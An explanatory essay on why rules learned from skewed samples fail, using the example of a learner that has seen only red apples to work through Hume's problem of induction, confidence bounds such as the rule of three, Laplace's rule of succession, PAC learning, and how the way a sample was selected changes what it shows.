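# Learning rules from skewed samples: why a learner shown only red apples concludes that all apples are red

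## What a rule learned from examples can and cannot claim

Inductive inference uses observed cases to draw conclusions about unobserved ones. A child who has met a few dogs expects the next one to bark, and a computer program that has processed thousands of labelled photographs labels new ones. The conclusion can be false even when all the observations are true. Philosophers have disputed the justification for induction since antiquity, and statisticians and computer scientists have worked out some of the conditions under which it succeeds.

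A learner that has seen only red apples is about the simplest case in which learning a rule from examples fails. Suppose the learner, a child or a program, has seen twenty apples, all red, and concludes that all apples are red. It will use that rule in a town whose shops hold 1,000 apples, 900 red and 100 green.

The twenty apples are the *training sample*, the examples from which the learner forms its rule. The 1,000 apples in the shops are the *target population*, all the cases, seen or unseen, to which the learner will apply the rule. "All apples are red" is the *rule*, or hypothesis, a general claim or procedure that gives an answer for every case. The green apple is a *missing case*, a kind of case that occurs in the target population but not in the sample. A sample is *skewed* when some kinds of case are absent from it or much rarer in it than in the target population.

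A rule in this sense need not be a sensible generalisation. *Inductive Inference*, a page of University of Regina course notes, gives two rules that fit the same three rows of numbers. One is the equation x + y = z. The other is a list that repeats the three observed values of y and gives y = 1 for everything else. They disagree on the first new case, x = 0 and z = 0, where the equation gives y = 0 and the list gives y = 1. The list counts as a rule just as the equation does, because it has an answer for every case.

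### Deduction, induction and changing one's mind

Introductions to induction often start from a comparison with deduction. All apples have seeds; this is an apple; so this has seeds. That argument is deductive, and if its premises are true its conclusion cannot be false. Now replace the opening premise: every apple that anyone has cut open so far had seeds; this is an apple; so this has seeds. The argument has become inductive. Both premises can be true and the apple in hand can still be seedless. Lumetta and Roy Choudhury (2022), in *An Example of Learning by Example*, a slide for an introductory computing course, give a version that goes wrong at once: limes, grapes, kiwis and apples are green, so all fruits are green. (The learner with twenty red apples would already object to one of the premises.)

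In *Precis of “Reliable Reasoning”* (2009), the philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni argue that the comparison is misleading because logic is a theory of what follows from what, and inference is something else. A conclusion may follow from a person's premises even though the person cannot reasonably accept it. Good reasoning then sometimes means giving up a premise.

Suppose a learner believes that all apples are red, and a shopkeeper tells it that there is an apple in a paper bag. It follows that the thing in the bag is red, but the learner opens the bag and sees something green. Logic shows only that the rule, the shopkeeper's statement and the learner's observation cannot all be right. The learner could drop the rule, decide that the thing is a pear and the shopkeeper was wrong, or look again in better light. Which of these is sensible depends on how good its evidence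 is for each belief, and logic alone doesn't provide that information.

Harman has argued this for decades, but not everyone fully agrees. *The Normative Status of Logic*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two replies. Some critics say he takes too narrow a view either of logic, since logicians have built formal systems that represent belief revision, or of what a theory of knowledge is for. Others accept his division between logic and reasoning but look for a principle that connects them. *The normative role of logic for reasoning* (Massolo, 2023) defends such principles, drawn from the rules of dialogue. The encyclopedia entry concedes, however, that Harman's objections defeat the simple principle that people ought to believe whatever their beliefs imply, and the paper bag example depends only on that principle being false.

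One objection in the entry concerns an author who has researched every claim in a book. The author has good reason to believe each claim, and also good reason to believe that the book contains at least one mistake. Similarly, a learner with fifty rules, each based on examples with no exceptions, can hold every rule and still expect some to fail.

The comparison also makes deduction look safer than it is. The deductive argument about seeds is only as safe as its premise that all apples have seeds, which people learned by cutting apples open. Any doubt about the premises of a deduction carries over to its conclusion. Harman and Kulkarni therefore propose judging a method of induction instead by how likely its conclusions are to be correct. Applying that standard requires saying how the observed cases relate to the unobserved ones, which is the old philosophical problem of induction.

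### Hume's problem, and what learning theory puts in its place

David Hume gave the best-known statement of the problem in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748). He asked what reasoning leads from "such objects have had such effects" to "similar objects will have similar effects". Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, states the missing link as a Uniformity Principle, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Hume argued that nothing could establish this principle. It cannot be strictly proved, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction; one can conceive of something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt. Nor can an argument from experience support it, because every such argument already assumes it.

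The learner cannot solve this problem by looking at more apples, because its evidence that unseen apples resemble seen ones would just be more seen apples. Hume thought only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience, but he traced the habit of learning from it to custom instead of reason. He also noticed that people do not generalize from every resemblance. Eggs look alike, yet nobody who has tasted one expects them all to taste the same. People wait for a long run of trials, and Hume admitted that he could find no reasoning that draws a conclusion from a hundred instances but not from a single one exactly like them. Henderson's survey describes many attempted solutions and reports that a good number of philosophers think the problem has none.

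Machine learning has its own version of the Uniformity Principle, which the University of Regina notes call the inductive learning hypothesis. It holds that a rule that does well on a sufficiently large set of training examples will also do well on unobserved examples. As stated, this is false for the apples. The rule "all apples are red" would fit twenty million apples from an orchard that grows only red ones, but it would still be wrong about green apples grown elsewhere.

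The condition that the slogan leaves out appears in statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics Harman and Kulkarni draw on. In the simplest case, they write, one unknown probability distribution governs both the data and the new cases, and each draw is independent of the others. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, in their review *Reliable Reasoning*, specify that the distribution must also stay the same over time. Under these conditions, and with real limits on which rules the learner may consider, enough data make it highly probable that the rule with the fewest errors in the sample has an error rate on new cases close to the lowest any permitted rule could achieve. This theorem requires the sample and the target population to come from the same source, but it does not require nature at large to be uniform. If the learner's twenty apples came from a supplier of red apples and the town's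 shops also buy green ones, the theorem gives no guarantee about the learner's error rate in the town.

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson warn that a statistical rule can fail when circumstances change. A rule can predict lung cancer quite well from nicotine-stained clothes, but it would stop doing so if the government introduced a policy of washing everyone's clothes, because the policy would change the distribution the rule was learned from. Similarly, a learner that did well in a town with only red apples would have trouble once a shop there started selling green ones.

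They also insist that predicting well and finding the truth are different aims. Suppose the learner must name the colour of each apple in the shops without looking, and knows the true proportions. Its best policy is to answer "red" every time, which is right for 900 apples in 1,000, even though it is false that all apples are red. The same distinction applies to curve fitting. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson quote the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's remark that someone who knows the true degree of a polynomial curve will often do better to fit one of lower degree when there are few observations. So even a genuinely low error rate supports only the claim that the rule seldom errs on cases like these, not the claim that all apples are red.

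### One green apple against any number of red ones

Formal learning theory, a branch of philosophy and computer science, studies how inquirers can reach correct answers from a stream of observations. Its basic form uses no probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002, last revised June 2026) calls a hypothesis verifiable if, whenever it is true, some finite number of observations will rule out all its rivals. It calls a hypothesis refutable if, whenever it is false, some finite number of observations will rule it out.

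The entry's own example is "all ravens are black", and the same reasoning applies to "all apples are red". This rule is refutable, since one green apple contradicts it. It is not verifiable, because twenty red apples, or twenty thousand, fit both the hypothesis that every apple is red and the hypothesis that the next one is green. "Some apple is green" is verifiable but not refutable, since one green apple proves it and no number of red ones disproves it. The exception is a finite population in which every member can be inspected. Someone who inspects all 1,000 apples in the shops can prove a rule about them, but after 999 red ones the last could still be green, and once it has been checked there is no unseen apple left to predict.

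A learner can protect its rule from green apples by weakening it, but then no finite run of observations can contradict the rule. For example, a learner might choose between "all apples are red apart from a finite number of exceptions" and "all apples are green apart from a finite number of exceptions". After 100 red apples and 50 green ones, either colour might be the exception. A learner that keeps its rule until the evidence contradicts it will therefore keep it forever, however many green apples it sees. The entry, which uses swans as its example, proposes that the learner switch only when more than 70% of the apples so far have the other colour. If one of the two claims is true, this method settles on the right one in the long run. The learner has to choose such a threshold deliberately, whereas "all apples are red" needs no threshold because a single green apple contradicts it.

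### Why hold a rule that nobody can prove

If no number of red apples proves the rule, a cautious learner might prefer to say nothing. Learning theorists argue against permanent caution by comparing ways of answering the question "are all apples red?" according to what each achieves over every possible sequence of apples. This argument does not assume that nature is uniform.

A bold learner conjectures "all apples are red" when it sees the first red apple and keeps that conjecture until it sees an apple of another colour. If every apple it will ever see is red, it is right from the start. If it sees a green one, it switches to "not all apples are red" and is right from then on. Either way, it changes its answer at most once.

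A sceptical learner that gives no opinion until it sees a green apple never says anything false. But if all apples are red, it never answers the question, while the bold learner reaches the truth.

A contrary learner sees only red apples and conjectures that there is a green one somewhere. If the apples keep coming up red, it must eventually switch to "all apples are red", or it will stay wrong forever if all apples really are red. After the switch, a green apple may appear and force it back. It has then changed its mind twice, and the first change replaced a true belief with a false one. The bold learner can change its mind only once, from a false belief to a true one.

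Judged only by the number of mind changes, "no opinion yet" is as acceptable after a run of red apples as "all apples are red", but "there is a green apple" is not. The learner could commit itself after one apple or wait for twenty. The bold learner will eventually reach the right answer to its question, but it can never know that it has. The bound on mind changes does not specify when this will happen, or limit how many wrong answers the learner gives before changing its mind.

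The defence's strongest assumption is that the learner will eventually see a green apple if there are any. The encyclopedia's entry states its hypothesis as "all (observed) ravens are black" and notes that some non-black ravens may stay hidden forever, in which case the generalisation at least gets the observations right. That is enough for an ornithologist who only wants to account for the birds she sees, but not for someone who will apply the rule to hidden cases. If the supplier never sends a green apple, the learner never changes its mind, which is a perfect score by this measure, but its rule is wrong about 100 apples in the town's shops. So the defence supports holding "all apples are red" as a working conjecture only where the learner keeps receiving apples that could contradict it.

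The learner must also recognise a counterexample. A green apple refutes the rule only for someone who accepts that it is an apple, as the paper bag showed. In the statistical learning set-up that Kelly and Mayo-Wilson describe, a teacher settles this by truthfully labelling every example, but a learner outside that set-up may have no teacher.

The bound of one change of mind applies to a question with two possible answers. A learner that chooses among many rules may have to change its mind many times. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Concept learning example*, a small teaching demonstration, starts with one apple (red, spherical, shiny, eight ounces) and a rule that requires all four properties. The next apple is yellow and weighs twelve ounces, so the rule has to change. After eight examples, five apples and three other things, the rule is looser and says that an apple is red or yellow,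 spherical or ovoid, and between six and fourteen ounces. An eight-ounce green apple still fails it. The ninth example satisfies every condition of the rule but is not an apple, because it is smoking, a property that none of the earlier descriptions included.

### Three situations behind one example

"The learner saw only red apples" can describe three different tasks, and a green apple has a different effect in each. In (a) the learner predicts the colour of apples. In (b) it learns to tell apples from green pears, and in (c) to tell apples from red tomatoes.

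| Task | Sample | What the sample leaves open | Result for a green apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Predict the colour of an apple | 20 red apples | Whether apples have other colours | The learner answers "red" and is wrong |
| (b) Tell apples from pears | 20 red apples, 20 green pears | Whether colour or shape marks an apple | "Pear" if the rule uses colour alone, "apple" if it uses shape alone |
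| (c) Tell apples from tomatoes | 20 red apples, 20 red tomatoes | Whether an apple has to be red | "Apple" if the rule ignores colour, "not an apple" if it requires red |

The argument about ravens fits situation (a). The learner has to give the apple's colour, and it repeats the only answer in its sample. If it then looks at the apple, it finds out at once that it was wrong.

In (b), every red thing in the sample is an apple and every green thing is a pear, so "apple if red" gets all forty examples right, as does "apple if apple-shaped". Colour may be a *shortcut* here, a feature that predicts the answer in the sample but not reliably in the target population. A learner that relies on it will mistake green apples for pears and red pears for apples.

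In (c), colour is a *constant feature*, meaning that it has the same value in every training example. It cannot separate apples from tomatoes, and a learner that called every red thing an apple would get only twenty of the forty right. The learner therefore has to use something else, such as shape. But it cannot tell from the sample whether an apple must also be red. The rules "apple-shaped" and "apple-shaped and red" give the same answers on all forty examples, but only the first would classify a green apple as an apple.

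Counting the possible rules shows that (b) and (c) leave the label of a green apple equally undecided. Suppose each thing is either red or green, and either apple-shaped or not. That gives four kinds of thing, and since a rule can assign yes or no to each kind, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules. The sample in (b) fixes the label for red apple-shaped things and green pear-shaped ones. Two kinds remain free, so four rules fit the sample perfectly, and two of those classify a green apple as an apple. The sample in (c) fixes the label for red apple-shaped and red tomato-shaped things, which again leaves four rules, two of which classify a green apple as an apple. Adding a thousand more examples of the same kinds to either sample would not change this split, but a single correctly labeled green apple would eliminate half of the remaining rules. Without such an example, the learner's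 answer depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one fitting rule to another.

Real tables of data mix the two patterns. Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) has one that records whether Aldo enjoyed his favourite sport on each of four days. He enjoyed it on the three sunny, warm days but not on the fourth, which was rainy and cold. The wind was strong every day. Sky and temperature behave like colour in (b), since either one alone separates the good days from the bad day, and wind behaves like colour in (c). Nobody can tell from these four days whether Aldo would enjoy the sport on a cold, sunny day, or on a calm day.

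The situations also differ in how easily the learner discovers its mistake. "All apples are red" is logically equivalent to "whatever is not red is not an apple". The learner in (a) uses the first form, so a green apple contradicts its rule. A learner in (b) or (c) that has made redness part of its test for apples uses the second form. It classifies a green apple as a pear, or simply as not an apple, and doesn't recognize the counterexample unless someone corrects the label.

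## Calculating what a random sample without green apples shows

Twenty red apples can make it improbable that many apples are green, but they cannot prove that all apples are red. The strength of this evidence depends on how the apples were chosen. This section assumes that they were drawn at random from the town's 1,000 apples. The formulas below do not apply to apples that a supplier has picked out or sorted.

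### How often a random sample has no green apple

Let p be the share of green apples. A single draw gives a red apple with probability 1 − p. If the learner puts each apple back before drawing again, the draws are independent and their probabilities multiply, so the probability that n draws include no green apple is (1 − p)^n.

In the town, p is 0.1. Twenty draws miss the green apples with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%, so roughly one learner in eight would see only red. Thirty draws miss them about 4% of the time. (A learner that keeps its apples does very slightly better, 4.0% instead of 4.2%, because each red apple it removes leaves the green ones a larger share of the rest.)

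Rare cases are much easier to miss. If only 1% of the apples were green, thirty draws would include no green apples 74% of the time. For a 95% chance of at least one green apple, the learner needs 29 draws when 10% of the apples are green, 299 when 1% are, and 2,995 when 0.1% are. The same arithmetic applies to tests in which people or programs try to provoke harmful output from an AI model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also gives a figure of 299 prompts for a harm rate of 1%.

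### The rule of three

Usually the learner does not know p, and has to run the calculation backwards. After n red apples and no green one, it looks for the share p at which such a run would have a probability of only 5%. That means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The 95% upper confidence bound on p, the share of green apples, is the share at which a random sample would contain only red apples 5% of the time. Any larger share would make such a sample rarer. The bound is 13.9% after twenty red apples, 9.5% after thirty and about 1% after three hundred.

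You can estimate p without a calculator. Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". It gives 15%, 10% and 1% for the same three samples. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications, and advised using it for n above 30. A surgeon who has had no complications in 100 operations can rule out a complication rate much above 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

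The margin of error taught in most introductory courses doesn't work for a sample with no green apples. Its formula multiplies the observed share of green apples by one minus that share, so when the share is zero, the interval runs from 0 to 0. The exact bound avoids this problem. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying the risk of AI agents, traces the bound to work by Clopper and Pearson in 1934.

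The 95% describes the method, not any particular result. Whatever the true share of green apples is, the method puts its bound below that share in at most 5% of samples. In the town, where 10% of apples are green, a learner that draws thirty apples and finds them all red will wrongly report that at most 9.5% are green. This happens to about 4% of learners that draw thirty apples there, and they can't tell from their samples that the bound is wrong.

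The bound also applies only to cases from the same source as the sample. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to turn plain descriptions into SysML v2, a formal language for engineering designs. The system ended without errors in all 604 test cases, which puts an upper bound of about 0.5% on its failure rate. The paper applies that figure only to cases from the mixture it tested, not to arbitrary descriptions.

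Comparing the probability of a run of red apples under two different shares of green ones shows how strongly the run favours the smaller share, which a bound does not show. Thirty red apples in a row have a probability of 4.2% if a tenth of all apples are green and 21.5% if a twentieth are, so the run favours the smaller share by a factor of five. For shares of 1% and 0.5%, the probabilities are 74% and 86%, so the run hardly distinguishes between them. Kaur finds the same pattern for a test of 520 prompts that provokes no harmful output. That result favours a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by a factor of almost 14, but 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3.

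Her analysis also implies that a sample can refute a rule and still be evidence for a smaller share of exceptions. One green apple among thirty refutes "all apples are red", but a sample with exactly one is more than twice as probable if 5% of apples are green as if 10% are, so it favors the 5% figure. A learner that only needs to know how often "red" will be wrong could reasonably be reassured by this sample.

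### The next apple and all the apples

The learner may want a probability instead of a bound, such as the probability that the next apple is red or that all 1,000 are. To calculate it, the learner needs a *prior*, meaning the probabilities it assigned to the possible shares of red apples before seeing any apples. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used a uniform prior, which treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

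The probability that all n apples in a sample are red can be found without calculus. A marker lands at random on a line from 0 to 1, and its position is the share of red apples. For each apple, another point lands at random on the line, and the apple is red if its point is to the left of the marker. All n apples are red exactly when the marker is the furthest right of the n + 1 points. Each point is equally likely to be furthest right, so the probability is 1/(n + 1).

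The probability of drawing thirty red apples in a row is therefore 1/31, and the probability of drawing thirty-one is 1/32. If the first thirty apples are red, the probability that the next one is also red is 1/32 divided by 1/31, which is 31/32, or about 97%. After n red apples in a row, the probability is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's *rule of succession*.

The same division gives the probability that all the apples are red. Before any draws, the probability that all N apples are red is 1/(N + 1), so after n red ones it is (n + 1)/(N + 1). For the town, that is 31/1,001, or about 3%. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, derives the result this way and recounts its history. The philosopher C. D. Broad drew attention to it in 1918, when he repeated Laplace's analysis for draws without replacement from a finite collection. Unlike the probability that the next apple is red, the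 probability that all are red depends on the size of the collection, and it stays small until the learner has examined a large part of the collection.

So the learner can be 97% sure that the next apple is red and 97% sure that there is a green one somewhere in the shops. These beliefs are consistent because 970 apples remain, and any of them could be green. The probability that the next 31 apples are all red is only 1/2. The logician Augustus De Morgan gave a similar example in the nineteenth century. If 100 instances have all fit a rule and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the remaining ones fitting it.

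Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise. He counted 1,826,213 days of recorded history. For a person who knows nothing except that count, his rule gives odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun will rise again. Later writers mocked him for this, but Zabell points out that they tended to leave out his next sentence, which said that the number is incomparably greater for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons.

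Many readers thought the figure for universal laws was far too low, even for such a person. The physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys wrote that it "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's" (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023, *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*).

The low figure comes mainly from the prior. A uniform prior treats each possible number of red apples, from 0 to 1,000, as equally likely, so "all 1,000 are red" starts with a probability of 1/1,001. Drawing 30 red apples multiplies that probability by 31, which raises it to only about 3%. With an unlimited supply of apples, the starting probability is zero, and no number of red apples can raise it. Zabell calls this the "hidden baggage" of an assumption that looks neutral.

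### Giving the law itself some weight

One response is to accept the low figure, as De Morgan did. He held that no finite experience makes it probable that the future will always agree with the past. The other response is to change the prior. Soon after Broad's paper, the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys proposed giving the general law a probability of its own. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) notes that they made this probability independent of the population's size, so that a law could become probable before anyone had sampled nearly the whole population.

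Suppose the learner gives a probability of 1/2 to the law that all apples are red and spreads the other 1/2 uniformly, as Laplace did. Thirty red apples are certain if the law is true and have a probability of 1/31 under the uniform prior. They are therefore 31 times as likely under the law, and the law's probability rises from 1/2 to 31/32.

Laplace's rule gave this number for the next apple, but now it applies to every apple. The probability that the next one is red also rises, to 1,023/1,024. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane published this approach in 1932 and noticed that the chance of an exception on the next case is now roughly inversely proportional to the square of the sample size, rather than to the sample size itself, as under Laplace's rule.

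*Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) describes how Jeffreys distinguished two ways a population can be uniform. A general rule may make it uniform, or it may happen to be uniform without one. A town's apples could all be red because of their genes, or because the shops happened to order no green ones this week. The following figures include both possibilities, for a random sample of thirty apples, all red, from a population of 1,000.

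| Prior weight on the law | Probability that the next apple is red | Probability that all 1,000 are red |
|---|---|---|
| None (uniform prior only) | 96.9% | 3% |
| 1% | 97.6% | 26% |
| 10% | 99.3% | 78% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 97% |

Every row uses the same thirty apples. The probability that the next apple is red barely changes between rows, but the probability that all apples are red ranges from very low to very high. Someone who hears that a learner is 97% sure that all apples are red should therefore ask how sure it was before it saw any. Seeing more apples reduces the disagreement, but slowly. After 300 red ones, a learner that gave the law a prior weight of 1% is 83% sure of it, while one with the uniform prior is only 30% sure.

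Other details of the prior also matter. The factor of 31 came from comparing the law with a rival under which a town was as likely to have mostly green apples as mostly red. A learner might instead think that most apples are probably red even if the law is false. Wagenmakers and colleagues give a formula for such rivals. If the share of red under the rival averages 90%, the factor drops from 31 to about 4.3, and with equal starting weights the probability of the law reaches 81%. They also consider a learner that has no particular colour in mind and divides the weight of 1/2 equally between "all" and "none". Its belief in "all red" rises only to 31/33, about 94%.

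Even the probability that the next apple is red depends slightly on which prior the learner uses to represent ignorance. *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, a page on the forum LessWrong, mentions another standard prior meant to be uninformative. After thirty red apples, that prior gives a 98.4% chance that the next one is red, compared with 96.9% under Laplace's.

Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, objects that Jeffreys corrected the calculation without solving the problem of induction, because the law's prior probability is arbitrary and no data can supply it. He is right that the thirty apples do not supply it. But leaving it out is also a choice, because it gives the law a probability of zero, which Zabell argues amounts to certainty that the law is false. A learner that is unsure has to choose some positive probability, for reasons that come from outside the sample. De Morgan thought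 that these reasons came from long experience of a world governed by uniform laws. Experience of other fruit suggests a low prior probability for apples, since grapes, plums and pears all come in several colours.

### A guarantee for a rule chosen from many

The calculations so far concerned a single rule, "all apples are red". A learner that has to tell apples from other fruit chooses among many rules, and if there are enough of them, a bad one may fit the sample by luck.

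In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced a framework for measuring this risk, which others named *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains why its guarantee has two allowances. It allows a small error rate, ε, because a learner could rule out very rare "corner cases" only by seeing practically everything, and a small probability of failure, δ, because the sample may be unlucky.

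For a finite set H of candidate rules, the guarantee follows from the formula for missing the green apples. Call a rule bad if it gives the wrong answer on more than a share ε of cases. A particular bad rule gets m random examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is the earlier formula with errors in place of green apples. If H contains |H| rules, the probability that at least one bad rule fits all the examples is at most |H| times as large. Since (1 − ε)^m is never more than exp(−εm), that probability is no greater than δ whenever

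m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many examples, any rule in H that fits them all has an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), a set of class notes, shows that the learner can therefore return any of the fitting rules. The guarantee assumes that H contains the correct rule, which ensures that at least one rule fits.

Suppose the learner describes each fruit by ten yes/no features, such as "red", "round" and "has a stalk", and considers only rules that are lists of conditions, such as "it is an apple if it is round and has a stalk and is not furry". A rule can require each feature, forbid it or leave it out, so there are 3^10 = 59,049 rules. If ε and δ are both 0.05, the learner needs (ln 59,049 + ln 20) / 0.05 ≈ 279.6 examples, which rounds up to 280.

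If the learner had considered only one rule, ln|H| would be zero and the formula would give 60 examples. The rule of three gives the same number, since 3/60 is 5%. Choosing among 59,049 rules requires only 220 more examples because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of rules.

The learner needs far more examples when nothing restricts the rules. Ten yes/no features distinguish 1,024 kinds of thing, so there are 2^1,024 possible rules. The formula then gives 14,256 examples, almost fourteen for each kind, so the learner would be close to memorising the answers. The sample size also rises if no candidate rule is perfect and the learner wants only to come within 5 percentage points of the best one. The class notes' formula for that case, (2/ε²) × ln(2|H|/δ), gives 11,740 examples for the 59,049 lists.

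When the set of rules is infinite, ln|H| is no longer usable, so learning theorists use the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. Harman and Kulkarni describe it as the largest number of examples that rules in the set can label in every possible way. For example, the rules "it is an apple if it weighs more than w", for any weight w, can give one fruit either label. But given two fruits of different weights, they can never call the lighter one an apple and the heavier one not. The VC dimension is therefore 1, although there are infinitely many rules. When the dimension is finite, learning theorists can again calculate how many examples are enough.

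### Wrong on every green apple

The guarantee limits the average error over cases drawn the same way as the sample, but not the error on any particular kind of case.

The learner must again tell apples from red tomatoes, and the shops now hold 19,000 tomatoes besides their 1,000 apples. The 100 green apples are therefore 0.5% of the 20,000 fruits. If the learner draws 280 fruits at random from the whole stock, the probability that none is a green apple is 0.995^280, or about 25%. In that case, "apple-shaped" and "apple-shaped and red" both fit every example, and the learner may return either. Suppose it returns the one that requires red.

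That rule gets every green apple wrong, but its overall error rate is 100 fruits in 20,000, or 0.5%, which is a tenth of what the guarantee permits.

To exclude a rule that fails on every green apple, the learner would have to lower ε to just below 0.5%, which takes about 2,800 examples. To choose that value, it must already know that green apples exist and roughly how rare they are. The additional examples also help only because fair sampling will eventually include a green apple.

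## Checking how the sample was collected

The calculations for random samples assume that each draw is as likely to pick any given green apple as any given red one. A supplier that removes the green apples before delivery breaks that assumption, but the thirty apples that arrive look the same whether or not any were removed. The *selection process* determines which cases can enter the sample. A learner can rarely work it out from the sample alone, so it has to ask how the sample was collected.

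### Thirty red apples from a sorting machine

Suppose the learner thinks the supplier's stock is equally likely to be all red or a tenth green. To update by Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies the odds that the stock is all red by how many times more probable the sample is if the stock is all red than if it is mixed. Thirty random draws from an all-red stock are certain to be red, while thirty from the mixed stock are all red only about 4% of the time. Drawing thirty red apples therefore raises the odds from 1:1 to about 24:1, and the probability that the stock is all red from 50% to 96%.

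If a sorting machine between the stock and the learner passes only red apples, the thirty apples the learner sees are certain to be red, whichever stock they came from. The odds stay at 1:1, so the learner should be as unsure as it was before. It has learned only that the supplier had at least thirty red apples.

Many sorting processes miss some of the items they are meant to remove. If the machine lets through half of the green apples, then 5 of every 95 apples that pass are green, and a run of thirty red ones is still some evidence that all the apples are red. The table uses the same two possibilities and the same starting probability of 50%.

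| Share of green apples that the machine lets through | Probability of thirty red apples from the mixed stock | Probability afterwards that the stock is all red |
|---|---|---|
| All (a random sample) | 4% | 96% |
| Half | 20% | 84% |
| A tenth | 72% | 58% |
| None | 100% | 50% |

More often the learner doesn't know whether there is a sorting machine. Suppose it gives sorting a 50% chance, whatever the stock. After thirty red apples, the probability that the stock is all red is 66%, and the probability that the supplier sorts has also risen to 66%. More red apples barely help. The probability that the stock is all red can never exceed two-thirds, because a mixed stock behind a sorting machine would also keep producing red apples. Even if the learner gives sorting only a 10% chance, the limit is 91%. The learner could find out more from one honest answer from the supplier than from a thousand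 more apples.

The supplier could also say how many apples went into the machine. If 30 went in and 30 came out, the machine removed none, and the sample is as good as a random one. If 33 went in, the learner knows that the machine removed three green ones.

### Picking apples or picking red things

Even without a sorting machine, a learner can end up with thirty red apples because of how it searches. It might pick apples and note their colour, which psychologists call *category sampling*. Or it might pick red things and note what kind of thing each one is, which they call *property sampling*. Category sampling tests the rule "all apples are red", which a green apple would refute. Property sampling tests the rule "only apples are red", which a red tomato would refute.

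| How the learner found thirty red apples | Could a green apple have turned up? | Could a red tomato have turned up? | Rule that the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| It picked apples and noted the colour | Yes | No | All apples are red |
| It picked red things and noted the kind | No | Yes | Only apples are red |
| It picked fruit of any kind and noted both | Yes | Yes | Both |
| It picked red apples | No | No | Neither |

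The arithmetic is the same whether a learner picks apples and checks their color or picks red things and checks whether they are apples. If a tenth of all red things are tomatoes, thirty randomly picked red things are all apples 4% of the time. But a learner that picks only red things would find thirty apples just as easily in a town full of green apples, so its sample can't show that all apples are red.

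The learner can also test "all apples are red" by searching among green things, because the rule is equivalent to "whatever is not red is not an apple". Suppose the green fruit in the shops consists of the 100 green apples and 500 pears. Each random pick then has a one in six chance of being an apple, and 17 picks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Picking randomly among all the apples takes 29 picks to reach the same chance. With 5,000 pears, the search among green fruit would take 152 picks, so this method works well only where green things are scarce.

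*Sampling frames, Bayesian inference and inductive reasoning* (Hayes, Banner and Navarro, 2017) gives the example of someone who wants to know which plants make them sneeze. If they test only sunflowers, the absence of daisies from their sample is no evidence that daisies are harmless. If they instead start from plants that gave a positive allergy test, and nearly all of these are sunflowers, the absence of daisies suggests that daisies are harmless.

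They also give an example in which an explorer has found small birds with a made-up property, "plaxium blood", and wonders whether large birds have it too. All, some or none of the small birds might have it, and the same is true of the large birds, so there are nine possible combinations. Finding a small bird with plaxium blood rules out the three combinations in which no small birds have it, leaving six.

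Under category sampling, the explorer caught small birds and tested their blood for plaxium. If any small birds lacked it, the explorer would probably have caught one, so the most plausible combinations are the three in which all small birds have plaxium blood. In two of those three, large birds can have it too. Under property sampling, the explorer collected animals with plaxium blood, and the most plausible combinations are the two in which no large bird has it. In one of these, some small birds lack plaxium blood, but the explorer could not have found them this way, just as a learner who collects red things cannot find a green apple.

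### What people make of identical evidence

Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, tested whether people consider how a sample was selected when they generalize from it. In their first experiment, 100 students played scientists on an unexplored island. Each student opened 20 of the 50 boxes on a screen and found a small, sparrow-like bird with plaxium blood in every one. Half of the students had read that the expedition had the time and money to sample only small birds. The other half had read that it sampled only animals that had passed a screening test for plaxium. Each student then estimated how many out of ten sparrows, pigeons, owls, ostriches, mice and lizards would have plaxium blood.

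Estimates fell as the animals became less like the birds in the boxes, and were lower overall among students who had read about the screening test. The paper reports a Bayes factor of about 14 for the effect of the cover story, which means the ratings are about 14 times more probable if that effect exists than if it does not.

Half the students in each group also saw five other animals, including an eagle and a frog, that did not have plaxium blood. Seeing these animals lowered the estimates in the category group, with a Bayes factor above 10,000. In the property group the Bayes factor was only 1.4, which is almost no evidence either way. This fits the theory. Students who knew about the screening test could already guess that other animals lacked plaxium, because otherwise some would have been in the boxes.

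The task came from the psychologists Chris Lawson and Charles Kalish, who had found the same narrowing in 2009. They pointed out that theories of induction based on similarity alone could not explain it, because a sparrow is as similar to an owl under one cover story as under the other.

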